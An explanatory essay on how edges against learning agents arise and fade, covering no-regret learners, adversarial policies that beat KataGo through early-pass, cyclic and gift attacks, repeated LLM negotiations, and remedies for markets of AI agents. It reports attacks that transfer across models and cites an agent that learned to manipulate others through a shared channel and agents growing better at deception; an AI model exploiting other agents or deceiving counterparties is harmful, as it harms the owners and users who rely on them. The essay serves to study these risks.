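A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average result comes to match that of the best single fixed action in hindsight. One way to build such a learner is to start with fictitious play, in which an agent counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to those frequencies. An opponent that knows this rule can predict the agent's next move and beat it every round, so the agent needs to add some randomness. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with the right amount of randomness, regret, the agent's total shortfall against the best fixed action, grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. Playing four times as many rounds therefore halves the upper bound on average regret.

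Nobody can keep beating such a learner at rock-paper-scissors. At least one of the three moves would have broken even or better against whatever the opponent has played, and the learner's average payoff comes to match that move's. But the guarantee is much weaker in buying and selling, where both sides can benefit.

Suppose a seller supplies parts to a buyer. In each round, the seller chooses whether to send good or poor parts and the buyer chooses how much to order, and neither sees the other's choice before choosing. Large orders of poor parts are especially costly to the buyer because they stop its production line.

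| Buyer's order | Buyer's profit, good parts | Buyer's profit, poor parts | Seller's profit, good parts | Seller's profit, poor parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $2 | −$5 | $2 | $16 |
| Small | $1 | −$1 | $1 | $8 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the buyer and seller meet only once, the seller earns more by supplying poor parts, whatever the buyer orders. The buyer expects this and orders nothing, so neither makes any money.

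The seller does better if it can commit to a strategy first and the buyer believes it. If the seller promises to send good parts in a random 80% of rounds, a large order becomes just worthwhile for the buyer. The seller then averages 0.8 × $2 + 0.2 × $16 = $4.80 a round, and the buyer averages 60 cents. This is the most the seller can earn by committing first to a strategy that the buyer then responds to, and economists call it the seller's Stackelberg value.

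Now suppose the buyer is a no-regret learner that nearly always picks the order size that would have earned the most over all past rounds. It places large orders while more than 80% of past deliveries were good, small orders while the share is between 50% and 80%, and no orders below that. A seller that knows this, and knows that they will trade 80 times, can send 40 good deliveries followed by 40 poor ones:

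| Rounds | Parts | Order | Good share by the end | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Good | Large | 100% | $80 | $80 |
| 41–50 | Poor | Large | 80% | $160 | −$50 |
| 51–80 | Poor | Small | 50% | $240 | −$30 |

The seller makes $480, or $6 a round, which is more than the $4.80 a round it could get by committing. The buyer makes nothing, whereas it would have made about $48 under the seller's promise. Yet the buyer has no regret, because always placing small orders would also have earned nothing, and always placing large ones would have lost $120.

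Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove the general results behind this example in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019). Under mild assumptions, a patient player can get at least the Stackelberg value from any no-regret learner. The player cannot get more than that if the learner has only two actions, but in some games it can if the learner has three or more and relies on past averages, as this buyer does.

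*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2018) models a seller who repeatedly auctions an item to a buyer whose value for it changes from round to round. If the buyer learns from past averages, the seller can design an auction that captures almost everything the items are worth to the buyer. That auction sometimes makes it worthwhile to bid more than the item is worth, which real bidders might find suspicious. In more ordinary auctions, the seller does best by lowering its minimum price over time. The buyer can protect itself by using a different learning algorithm, which limits the seller to what it could earn by charging the best fixed price.

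Swap regret, a stronger test than ordinary regret, would have exposed the seller's trick. It measures how much better the agent would have done by replacing one of its actions with another *every time it used that action*. The buyer placed small orders in 30 rounds and received poor parts in all of them. Ordering nothing in those rounds would have left it $30 better off. An algorithm whose average swap regret falls to zero could not keep making this mistake.

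Deng and his coauthors prove that a patient player cannot get more than the Stackelberg value from a learner with no swap regret, except by an amount per round that shrinks toward zero. In the example, if the buyer has no swap regret, large orders must have been its best choice for the rounds in which it placed them, so at least 80% of the parts in those rounds must have been good. The seller can then average no more than $4.80 in those rounds. By the same argument, the seller can average no more than $4.50 in the rounds with small orders, so its overall average can't exceed $4.80.

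The limit applies only to what the seller gains over many rounds, and known algorithms take longer to achieve low swap regret when an agent has many possible actions. The seller also needs information that real agents may lack, such as the buyer's learning rule and roughly how long the trading will last. A buyer that gave more weight to recent deliveries would have cut its orders much sooner. These theorems show what a well-informed, patient opponent could take, but not how often agents lose money this way.

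### Patching a Go program

Researchers have used the board game Go to test whether a losing program can learn to stop losing. KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. These programs practised against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could check how its neural network would respond to any position but had no access to the network's internal workings.

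The first successful attack program got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result.

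The researchers repeated the training against the patched version and found a different attack. The new program lured KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo did not detect the danger in time. This cyclic attack won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. Even at 10 million positions per move, the unpatched KataGo lost 72% of games.

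The attackers are poor Go players. They beat KataGo but lose to amateurs whom KataGo beats. Their wins therefore show that KataGo is exploitable, and their win rate is a lower limit on how exploitable it is, because a better attack might win more often.

KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original cyclic attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games without looking ahead at all, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But the attackers could train again too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others against new attackers:

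| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | New cyclic attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Extra training positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training positions, to December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Extra training positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

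The 47% comes from earlier work by Wang and colleagues, and the 27% from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR AI. The rise from 27% to 56% shows that another five months of patching did not solve the problem. It does not prove that KataGo became easier to beat between December and May, because the attackers also differed.

In each round of the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker to beat KataGo and trained KataGo to resist it. KataGo usually learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games and kept beating the earlier ones, but then lost to the next attacker. All the attackers used some form of the cyclic trick, varying details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo seems to have learned each one separately.

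The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network, which processes small areas of the board at a time. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original cyclic attacker had never played this program but still won 2.5% of games when it examined 512 positions per move. An attacker trained specifically against the program won much more often, as the table shows.

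Retraining also revealed a new type of weakness. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but it worked less well when KataGo examined more.

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues trained one attacker from an early starting point, without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. It won 81% of games against the nine-round defence when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096 positions, even after further training. The original cyclic attacker had won 97% against the undefended program at 4,096 positions.

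Defending against a known attack also took little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. But KataGo has to handle every attack, because one that works is enough to beat it. The final attacker had used only 26% as much computing power as KataGo, whose total must include its original training.

Patching a system can therefore remove one attack's edge without stopping the attacker from finding another. The original cyclic attack almost stopped working against the patched versions, but retraining the attacker restored much of its success. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same pattern in a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut successful attacks on its main weak point from 36,610 to 1,339, but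 a newly trained attacker found another weak point.

The attacker has a large advantage in these experiments because it can practise against a fixed copy of the defender for as long as it likes, and the defender cannot change until the attacker has finished. Bookmakers do not give bettors copies of their pricing systems to practise against, and they can close an account after a few suspicious bets. Tseng and colleagues suggest that programs might defend themselves better if they could update while an attacker was still learning to beat them.

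KataGo's developers have since released their own transformer network, which the Go-analysis company AI Sensei describes as significantly stronger in *Transformers are here*. Greater strength is little evidence that the cyclic attack no longer works, because KataGo was already superhuman when the attack first beat it.

### Language models that bargain repeatedly

A language-model agent can adapt without retraining if it has a record of earlier rounds to read. Liu and colleagues tested whether such a record is enough by having two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, negotiate 20 times in a row as buyer and seller. Each agent had one of seven styles, such as cunning, desperate or fair-minded, and saw the results of all earlier negotiations. For most pairs of styles, the first agent did about as well in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

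This is fairly direct evidence that an early advantage can last. The seller's cost and the buyer's budget set a fixed amount to divide, so in any deal, a better price for one agent was a worse price for the other. The agent that got the worse price could see this in its record, but usually failed to improve. The same might not be true of newer models.

Liu and colleagues then gave one agent a better way to use the record. Before each message, the agent came up with several strategies, simulated the rest of the negotiation under each, and chose the one with the best result. In these simulations, a second model played the opponent, based on how the opponent had behaved so far. In the main tests, the seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's budget was 63, so they had 20 to divide.

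The method's results improved over repeated negotiations, even though its opponents also kept their full history and could adapt. With three other models in place of Gemini, it had the best average in 11 of 12 comparisons with simpler methods, though some leads were small. It also did better than opponents that used three earlier methods for learning from experience.

An agent can make some of this gain without hurting its opponent. In another of their games, each agent held 25 units of something worth five times as much to the other, and both would gain 50 by swapping one for one. The agents' combined gains were highest when both used the simulation method, so better modelling of a counterparty can help an agent find good deals as well as take a larger share.

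The method may also create a new weakness. It models the opponent's average past behaviour, as the buyer of parts did, so a patient opponent might behave generously for a while and then take advantage. Liu and colleagues did not test such an opponent. The theorems do not settle whether this strategy would work, because a language model that reads a transcript may detect a sudden change that a simple average would hide.

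*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) tested learning over longer negotiations. In its simulation, two agents each run three countries and negotiate tariffs and shares of trade. The simulation then calculates how much trade takes place and how it affects each economy. The learning agent keeps notes on which deals worked and how reliable each country was.

Over 20 simulations of five years each, the learning agent's score rose from 58.2 in the first three simulations to 73.2 in the last three. A version that wiped its notes after each simulation rose from 58.4 to 65.2. It carried nothing over, so its improvement must have come from chance or from differences between the simulations. The fairest estimate of what learning added is therefore the final gap of 8 points, not the full rise of 15.

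The opponent in this test did not learn from one simulation to the next, so the experiment cannot show whether an advantage would last if the opponent adapted. The score measures the health of the agent's own economies, including growth, inflation and unemployment. A higher score could come from trade that helped both sides, so it doesn't show how much the agent took from its rival. Both agents used GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old by 2026 standards.

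*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studied how consistently agents behave. Pairs of small language models played four simple games for ten rounds, in 19,200 pairings. Both players saw the earlier moves and payoffs. In half of the pairings, they also exchanged a non-binding, one-sentence message before each round. On average, agents changed their move between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them.

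Most of the switching was not a useful response to the other player. In one game, two players who both choose A get 3 points each, and two who both choose B get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose B gets 5 and the other gets 1. When copies of the model Qwen 2.5 7B played this game without messages, both switched between A and B every round in 583 of 600 pairings. In 88% of those, they made the same choice each round and averaged 1.5 points. An agent that noticed the pattern could have chosen the opposite of its partner's move each round and averaged 3, as long as its partner kept alternating.

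So these agents failed to exploit even a completely predictable partner. Messages led them to both choose A more often and raised their average payoffs, but a player that sticks to one move is as easy to predict as one that alternates. Neither player was trying to exploit the other, and Lorè and colleagues did not measure whether an early lead shrank. The models were also much smaller than 2026's leading models.

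In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents based on Anthropic's Claude models attacked and defended the software of two simulated robots, a car that had to drive 60 metres and a humanoid that had to walk three. Five attackers and one defender revised their programs over eight generations. In the driving test, new attacks defeated earlier defences and the defender then partly recovered, but a few failures persisted. By the fifth and sixth generations, the attackers had begun to target the new defence.

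The advantage therefore moved back and forth instead of fading steadily. But each robot had only one run, so chance could explain much of the pattern. The attackers were also trying to make the robots fail, not to earn money.

None of these experiments measures the half-life of an edge against an opponent that is learning to stop it. A small change to Liu and colleagues' negotiations could make that possible. An agent would find a profitable tactic in the early rounds, then keep using it unchanged against two opponents, one that remembers every deal and one whose memory the researchers wipe after each deal. If the agent's profit fell faster against the opponent with a memory, the difference would show how much of the decline came from that opponent's learning.

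## What to expect when many AI agents probe each other

Agents can keep making money after an edge fades if they find new edges fast enough. How many agents can do this depends on how often they find edges, how long each edge lasts and how much the search costs.

### An illustration of discovery against decay

The following model is only an illustration. Its numbers are made up, except for the 18-month half-life, which is Meng and Chen's estimate for recent stock-picking strategies.

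Suppose a group of agents finds ten new edges a month, each worth $1,000 a month at first. An edge earns about $26,000 over its life if its half-life is 18 months, but only about $1,440 if its half-life is one month. After a while, the profit that old edges lose each month matches the profit that new ones add, and

total monthly profit = new edges per month × lifetime profit per edge

That comes to $260,000 a month with the longer half-life and $14,400 with the shorter one. To keep making $260,000 with the shorter half-life, the group would need to find 180 edges a month, 18 times as many as before.

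The agents' earnings also have to cover the cost of their search. If each agent costs $2,000 a month to run, ten discoveries a month can support 130 agents at the longer half-life but only seven at the shorter one. If the running cost fell to $100, the same discoveries could support 144 agents at the shorter half-life, but each would make only about $100 a month before costs.

More agents should find more edges, but they also wear each edge out sooner. Suppose each agent finds one new edge a month, and the half-life is 180 months divided by the number of agents:

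| Agents | New edges per month | Half-life | Total monthly profit before search costs | Profit per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 18 months | $260,000 | $26,000 |
| 60 | 60 | 3 months | $260,000 | $4,330 |
| 130 | 130 | 1.4 months | $260,000 | $2,000 |
| 180 | 180 | 1 month | $260,000 | $1,440 |

At a running cost of $2,000, agents keep joining until there are about 130 of them, and together they spend the whole $260,000 on searching. If the cost falls to $200, there is room for 1,300 agents and the half-life of an edge shortens to about four days, but as a group, the agents still spend everything they make.

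The total stays constant only because of the formula chosen for the half-life and because every agent finds a different edge. Agents that search in similar ways would earn less. If 180 agents together found only 60 different edges a month, each would make about $480. The near-identical World Cup forecasts suggest that such overlap could be common.

Meng and Chen describe a similar outcome, which they call a Red Queen equilibrium. Firms keep investing in AI even though the last one to adopt it gains nothing, partly because managers fear standing out. Meng and Chen conclude that, as a group, the firms using AI earn nothing after costs. This seems to conflict with their assumption that some firms pay less for AI than others, since the firms with lower costs should still profit when the last adopter breaks even.

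### How AI agents differ from traders and bettors

Most evidence on how edges end comes from people and fairly simple programs. AI agents have some features that would make edges last longer and others that would end them sooner.

Thousands of agents can run on the same model, so someone who finds a flaw in that model can profit from it again with each copy, whereas a bettor's bad habit is worth little to others because only one person has it. A flaw that costs $5,000 to find and earns $2 per agent loses money against one agent but brings in $20,000 from 10,000 copies. The same flaw may also work against other companies' models. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) found that attacks developed on one model worked on others 88% as often, on average, as attacks developed on those models directly. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) attributes part of this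 overlap to distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Attackers will therefore probably put most of their effort into popular models.

Running many copies of one model also helps the defender. Human traders learn about a mistake one at a time, whereas a developer can correct every copy with a single update. If attackers need 20 days to reach all 10,000 agents and the developer sends out a fix after two days, they earn only $2,000, less than they spent finding the flaw. Edges against popular models should therefore pay well and end suddenly. They will last longer if owners keep using old versions, or if the fix stops only one form of the attack, as happened with Go programs.

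Agents can easily get new accounts. A service can check faces or fingerprints to tell whether its users are different people, but *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that this does not work for agents, because anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) concludes that reputation alone may fail to discipline an agent whose owner can easily drop one identity and create another.

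A good reputation can also be cheap to fake. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registers of AI agents, has been in use on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026 and lets agents rate one another. According to *AgentValve* (2026), submitting a rating typically costs 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.42 cents on BNB Chain, another blockchain. At those prices, a thousand false ratings would cost $55 on Ethereum or $4.20 on BNB Chain. Bans and bad ratings should therefore work less well against agents than against people, unless something else makes new accounts expensive.

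Agents can also try many more offers than people can. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, notes that a negotiating agent is limited mainly by computing power, not time. It can start early, bargain with many sellers at once and keep going longer than a person would. Suppose one seller in 200 makes a mistake worth $20 to the buyer. A person who spends $5 worth of time on each seller would spend $1,000 to gain that $20, while an agent that spends two cents on each would spend $4. Agents will therefore look for mistakes that used to be too small to be worth finding, and sellers will have to deal with many more offers that don't lead to a sale.

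Some owners will not notice that their agents are losing. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people rated the weaker model's deals almost exactly as fair as the stronger model's. Shahidi and colleagues expect dealings between agents to become harder for consumers to inspect. They also warn that an agent supplied by a shopping platform may steer its user towards whatever suits the platform. Neither source establishes how common unnoticed losses are.

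Even a careful owner might struggle to spot these losses. Suppose an agent overpays by $2 on average, but the gap between price and fair value has a standard deviation of $20. By the formula used earlier for bettors, the loss would take about 400 purchases to stand out, which is 20 years for an owner who makes 20 purchases a year. A developer with 10,000 such customers would reach 400 purchases within a day, so it could detect the loss almost immediately if it could see the prices and knew what the goods were worth. How long such an edge lasts may therefore depend more on the developer than on the owners.

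### When to expect each outcome

An edge should decay quickly when rivals can see it and have time to compete for it, or when one developer or operator can see the losses and fix the cause. The exploiter can try to hide, but hiding may reduce its profit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of spoofing, the practice of placing orders only to mislead other traders about supply or demand. The spoofer could adapt to evade improved detectors, but its orders then misled other traders less. Evidence against the forecast of quick decay would be a price gap that stays open for minutes at a time and pays as much after costs as it did a year earlier, even though more agents now trade on it.

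Exploitation is more likely to last where each loss is small, prices are private and the losing agent's developer cannot see the results or has no reason to act. Haggling over second-hand goods fits this description. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "policy exploitation" for finding a flaw in a counterparty agent and building a strategy around it, and predicts that stronger agents will be best at this. The forecast of lasting exploitation would look wrong if people with weaker agents soon got the same prices as everyone else, without upgrading their agents or seeing a published comparison.

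A business will probably exclude winning agents if it pays their winnings itself, can recognise them and can stop them from returning under new names. An exchange that earns fees from every trade has less reason to exclude them. The bookmaker Pinnacle already accepts skilled bettors, so one more firm like it would be weak evidence against this forecast. The forecast would be wrong if most bookmakers knowingly took large bets from winning agents at the odds they offer everyone else.

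When nobody can tell who the winners are, the losers may leave, possibly suddenly once the number of winners passes a tipping point. The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, describes one way this could happen in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026). A trading algorithm learns to recognise the early signs of a pension fund's large order, buys first and makes the rest of the order more expensive. The fund then moves its trading to private venues.

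*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) describes a more extreme, theoretical economy in which powerful agents and less capable ones trade only within their own groups. The paper assumes that every buyer gets more from the powerful agents' products than from anything the others sell, so the split comes from unequal products and does not require exploitation.

The exit forecast would be hard to defend if people who knew they were losing to stronger agents stayed as long as people breaking even.

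A costly race is likely where new opportunities keep appearing and a small lead lets one agent take most of each. Rivals can together spend most of the prize trying to win it. Stock traders used to compete mainly on speed, but AFM reports that they increasingly prioritize computing power for their models. This race may be less wasteful than the old one, because a better model can make prices more accurate, while a faster cable mostly changes who profits. A fall in rivals' total spending would count against the forecast of a costly race if the prizes, the rules and the number of rivals stayed the same and equipment had not become cheaper.

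### Three published views

Shahidi, Hammond and AFM's researchers all expect AI agents to bring both gains and new problems, but they emphasise different ones:

| | Expected gains | Expected problems | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahidi and colleagues | Cheaper search, bargaining and contracts | Congestion and deliberately confusing prices | Economic theory and studies of online markets |
| Hammond and colleagues | More automation, with wider benefits | Shared failures, conflict, collusion and exploitation of weaker agents | Past research, real incidents and small experiments |
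| AFM | Tighter spreads and better prices for investors | Similar models reacting together and exploitation of large orders | Past research, examples and imagined scenarios |

None of the three has measured a large economy of AI agents. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that most of the risks they describe had not yet emerged. AFM found in April 2026 that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was still not widespread in capital markets.

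Shahidi and colleagues are the most optimistic about consumers. Some firms profit from customers' mistakes, for example by selling phone contracts that don't match how people use their phones, and a good agent would avoid those contracts. But they also give reasons for doubt. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, and it did not. Firms may respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare. Agents can also hinder one another. If everyone uses AI to send more job applications, employers have more to sort through and may find it harder to pick the right person.

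Researchers disagree most sharply about how much a better agent will be worth. Shahidi and colleagues expect the benefit of extra computing power to level off, after which companies might give agents away and earn money from advertising, as search engines do. Hammond and colleagues worry that people who pay for more computing power will get agents that can out-negotiate or exploit everyone else's.

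Both could be right about different tasks. An agent looking for a cheap flight may soon be good enough that a better one would hardly help. But when two agents haggle over a fixed amount, even a small advantage can be worth paying for. Project Deal is consistent with this, although the estimated saving for buyers was small.

The benefits AFM hopes for in trading and the harms it fears could also occur together. Firms that predict prices better lose less to informed traders and can offer narrower spreads, but the same skill helps them spot large orders and trade ahead of them. Suppose the spread on a share narrows by one cent, which saves a buyer half a cent per share, while trading ahead of large orders raises the average price those buyers pay by two cents. Someone buying 100 shares saves 50 cents, but a pension fund buying a million shares pays $15,000 more, even after its saving on the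 spread. Looking only at average spreads, researchers would conclude that everyone had gained, so they should measure trading costs separately for large orders.

AFM also worries that many trading models will react to the same information in the same way. Its example is a false post from April 2025, in which an account with about 1,100 followers said President Trump was considering a pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, went from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%. This shows how fast a rumour can move a market, but it is weak evidence about AI because human traders could have believed the post too.

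Hammond and colleagues warn that when agents exploit each other's weaknesses, they force each other to improve, and some of the new skills may be unwelcome. In one experiment they cite, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use tools, and in another an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. An edge may therefore disappear because both agents have become better at deception, which measures of profit would miss.

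### Remedies for the whole system

Some responses work only if most of a market adopts them. AFM proposes that every agent able to place, change or cancel an order should have a sponsor of record, a person or company that answers for it. Any agent it creates would have the same regulatory status. Hammond and colleagues suggest agent IDs partly because a reputation is useful only if it stays attached to whoever earned it. IDs would make bans more effective and help investigators link accounts with the same owner.

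They would also make it easier to exclude agents merely for winning, and owners would lose some privacy. Shahidi and colleagues note that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that sellers would not raise their prices. An agent with a public ID could not buy anonymously. A registrar could keep owners' names secret and confirm only that each agent has a sponsor, but everyone would have to trust the registrar.

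Deposits make new accounts expensive without revealing who owns them. Suppose an agent can gain $40 by cheating, and the market catches half of all cheats and keeps their deposits. Cheating loses money on average only if the deposit is more than $80. At 5% interest, tying up $80 costs an honest agent $4 a year, which is trivial for an agent that trades thousands of dollars but too much for one that earns a dollar a year from tiny payments. *Anduin* (2026) makes a similar objection to deposits and instead rates sellers using payments already recorded on blockchains. Its rating method is designed to make fake customers expensive.

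*AgentValve* is designed to limit the damage from fake accounts. In its network, each agent sets how much it trusts others, and a cheat cannot increase the total trust it receives from honest agents by creating more accounts. This would probably put honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because they could do little business until someone trusted them.

Charging agents for each attempt would discourage them from flooding a site with requests. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for reading their pages, as Shahidi and colleagues describe. But a flat charge also applies to harmless agents, such as those that compare prices, and could leave their users with fewer offers.

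Sharing information about flaws could help developers fix them before more agents lose money. Hammond and colleagues want companies and government AI safety institutes to share this information, but expect private companies to build too few tools for reporting incidents. A company that reports a flaw in its own agent bears the cost and embarrassment, while its rivals also benefit.

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so timing matters. Suppose a flaw costs agents' owners $10,000 a day, and sharing it would cut the time to a fix from 30 days to five. If only developers learned of it, losses would fall from $300,000 to $50,000. If a public warning led to ten times as many attacks during those five days, losses would rise to $500,000. Telling developers first is safer here, though owners who could have switched off their agents would not know to do so. Someone also has to check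 the reports, which became a heavy burden for curl's volunteers.

Developers could also test their agents together before releasing them, which could reveal failures that isolated tests miss. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a negotiating agent trained only on isolated negotiations made far fewer deals once rival agents competed with it for scarce customers. Training it against rivals prevented that failure, but the agent then did badly because the data it received in use didn't match its training data. Joint tests would require companies to share agents they may prefer to keep secret, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange this.

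Using a wider variety of models could stop one flaw from affecting everyone, but only if the models have different weaknesses. Some people would also have to use a model that suits them less well, and developers would have to fix more flaws separately.

A market can also change how it matches orders, which it can do without identifying anyone. Taiwan's stock exchange used frequent batch auctions until 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a study of the switch, which found that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. The auctions seem to have protected slower investors while making those shares harder to trade and their prices less accurate.
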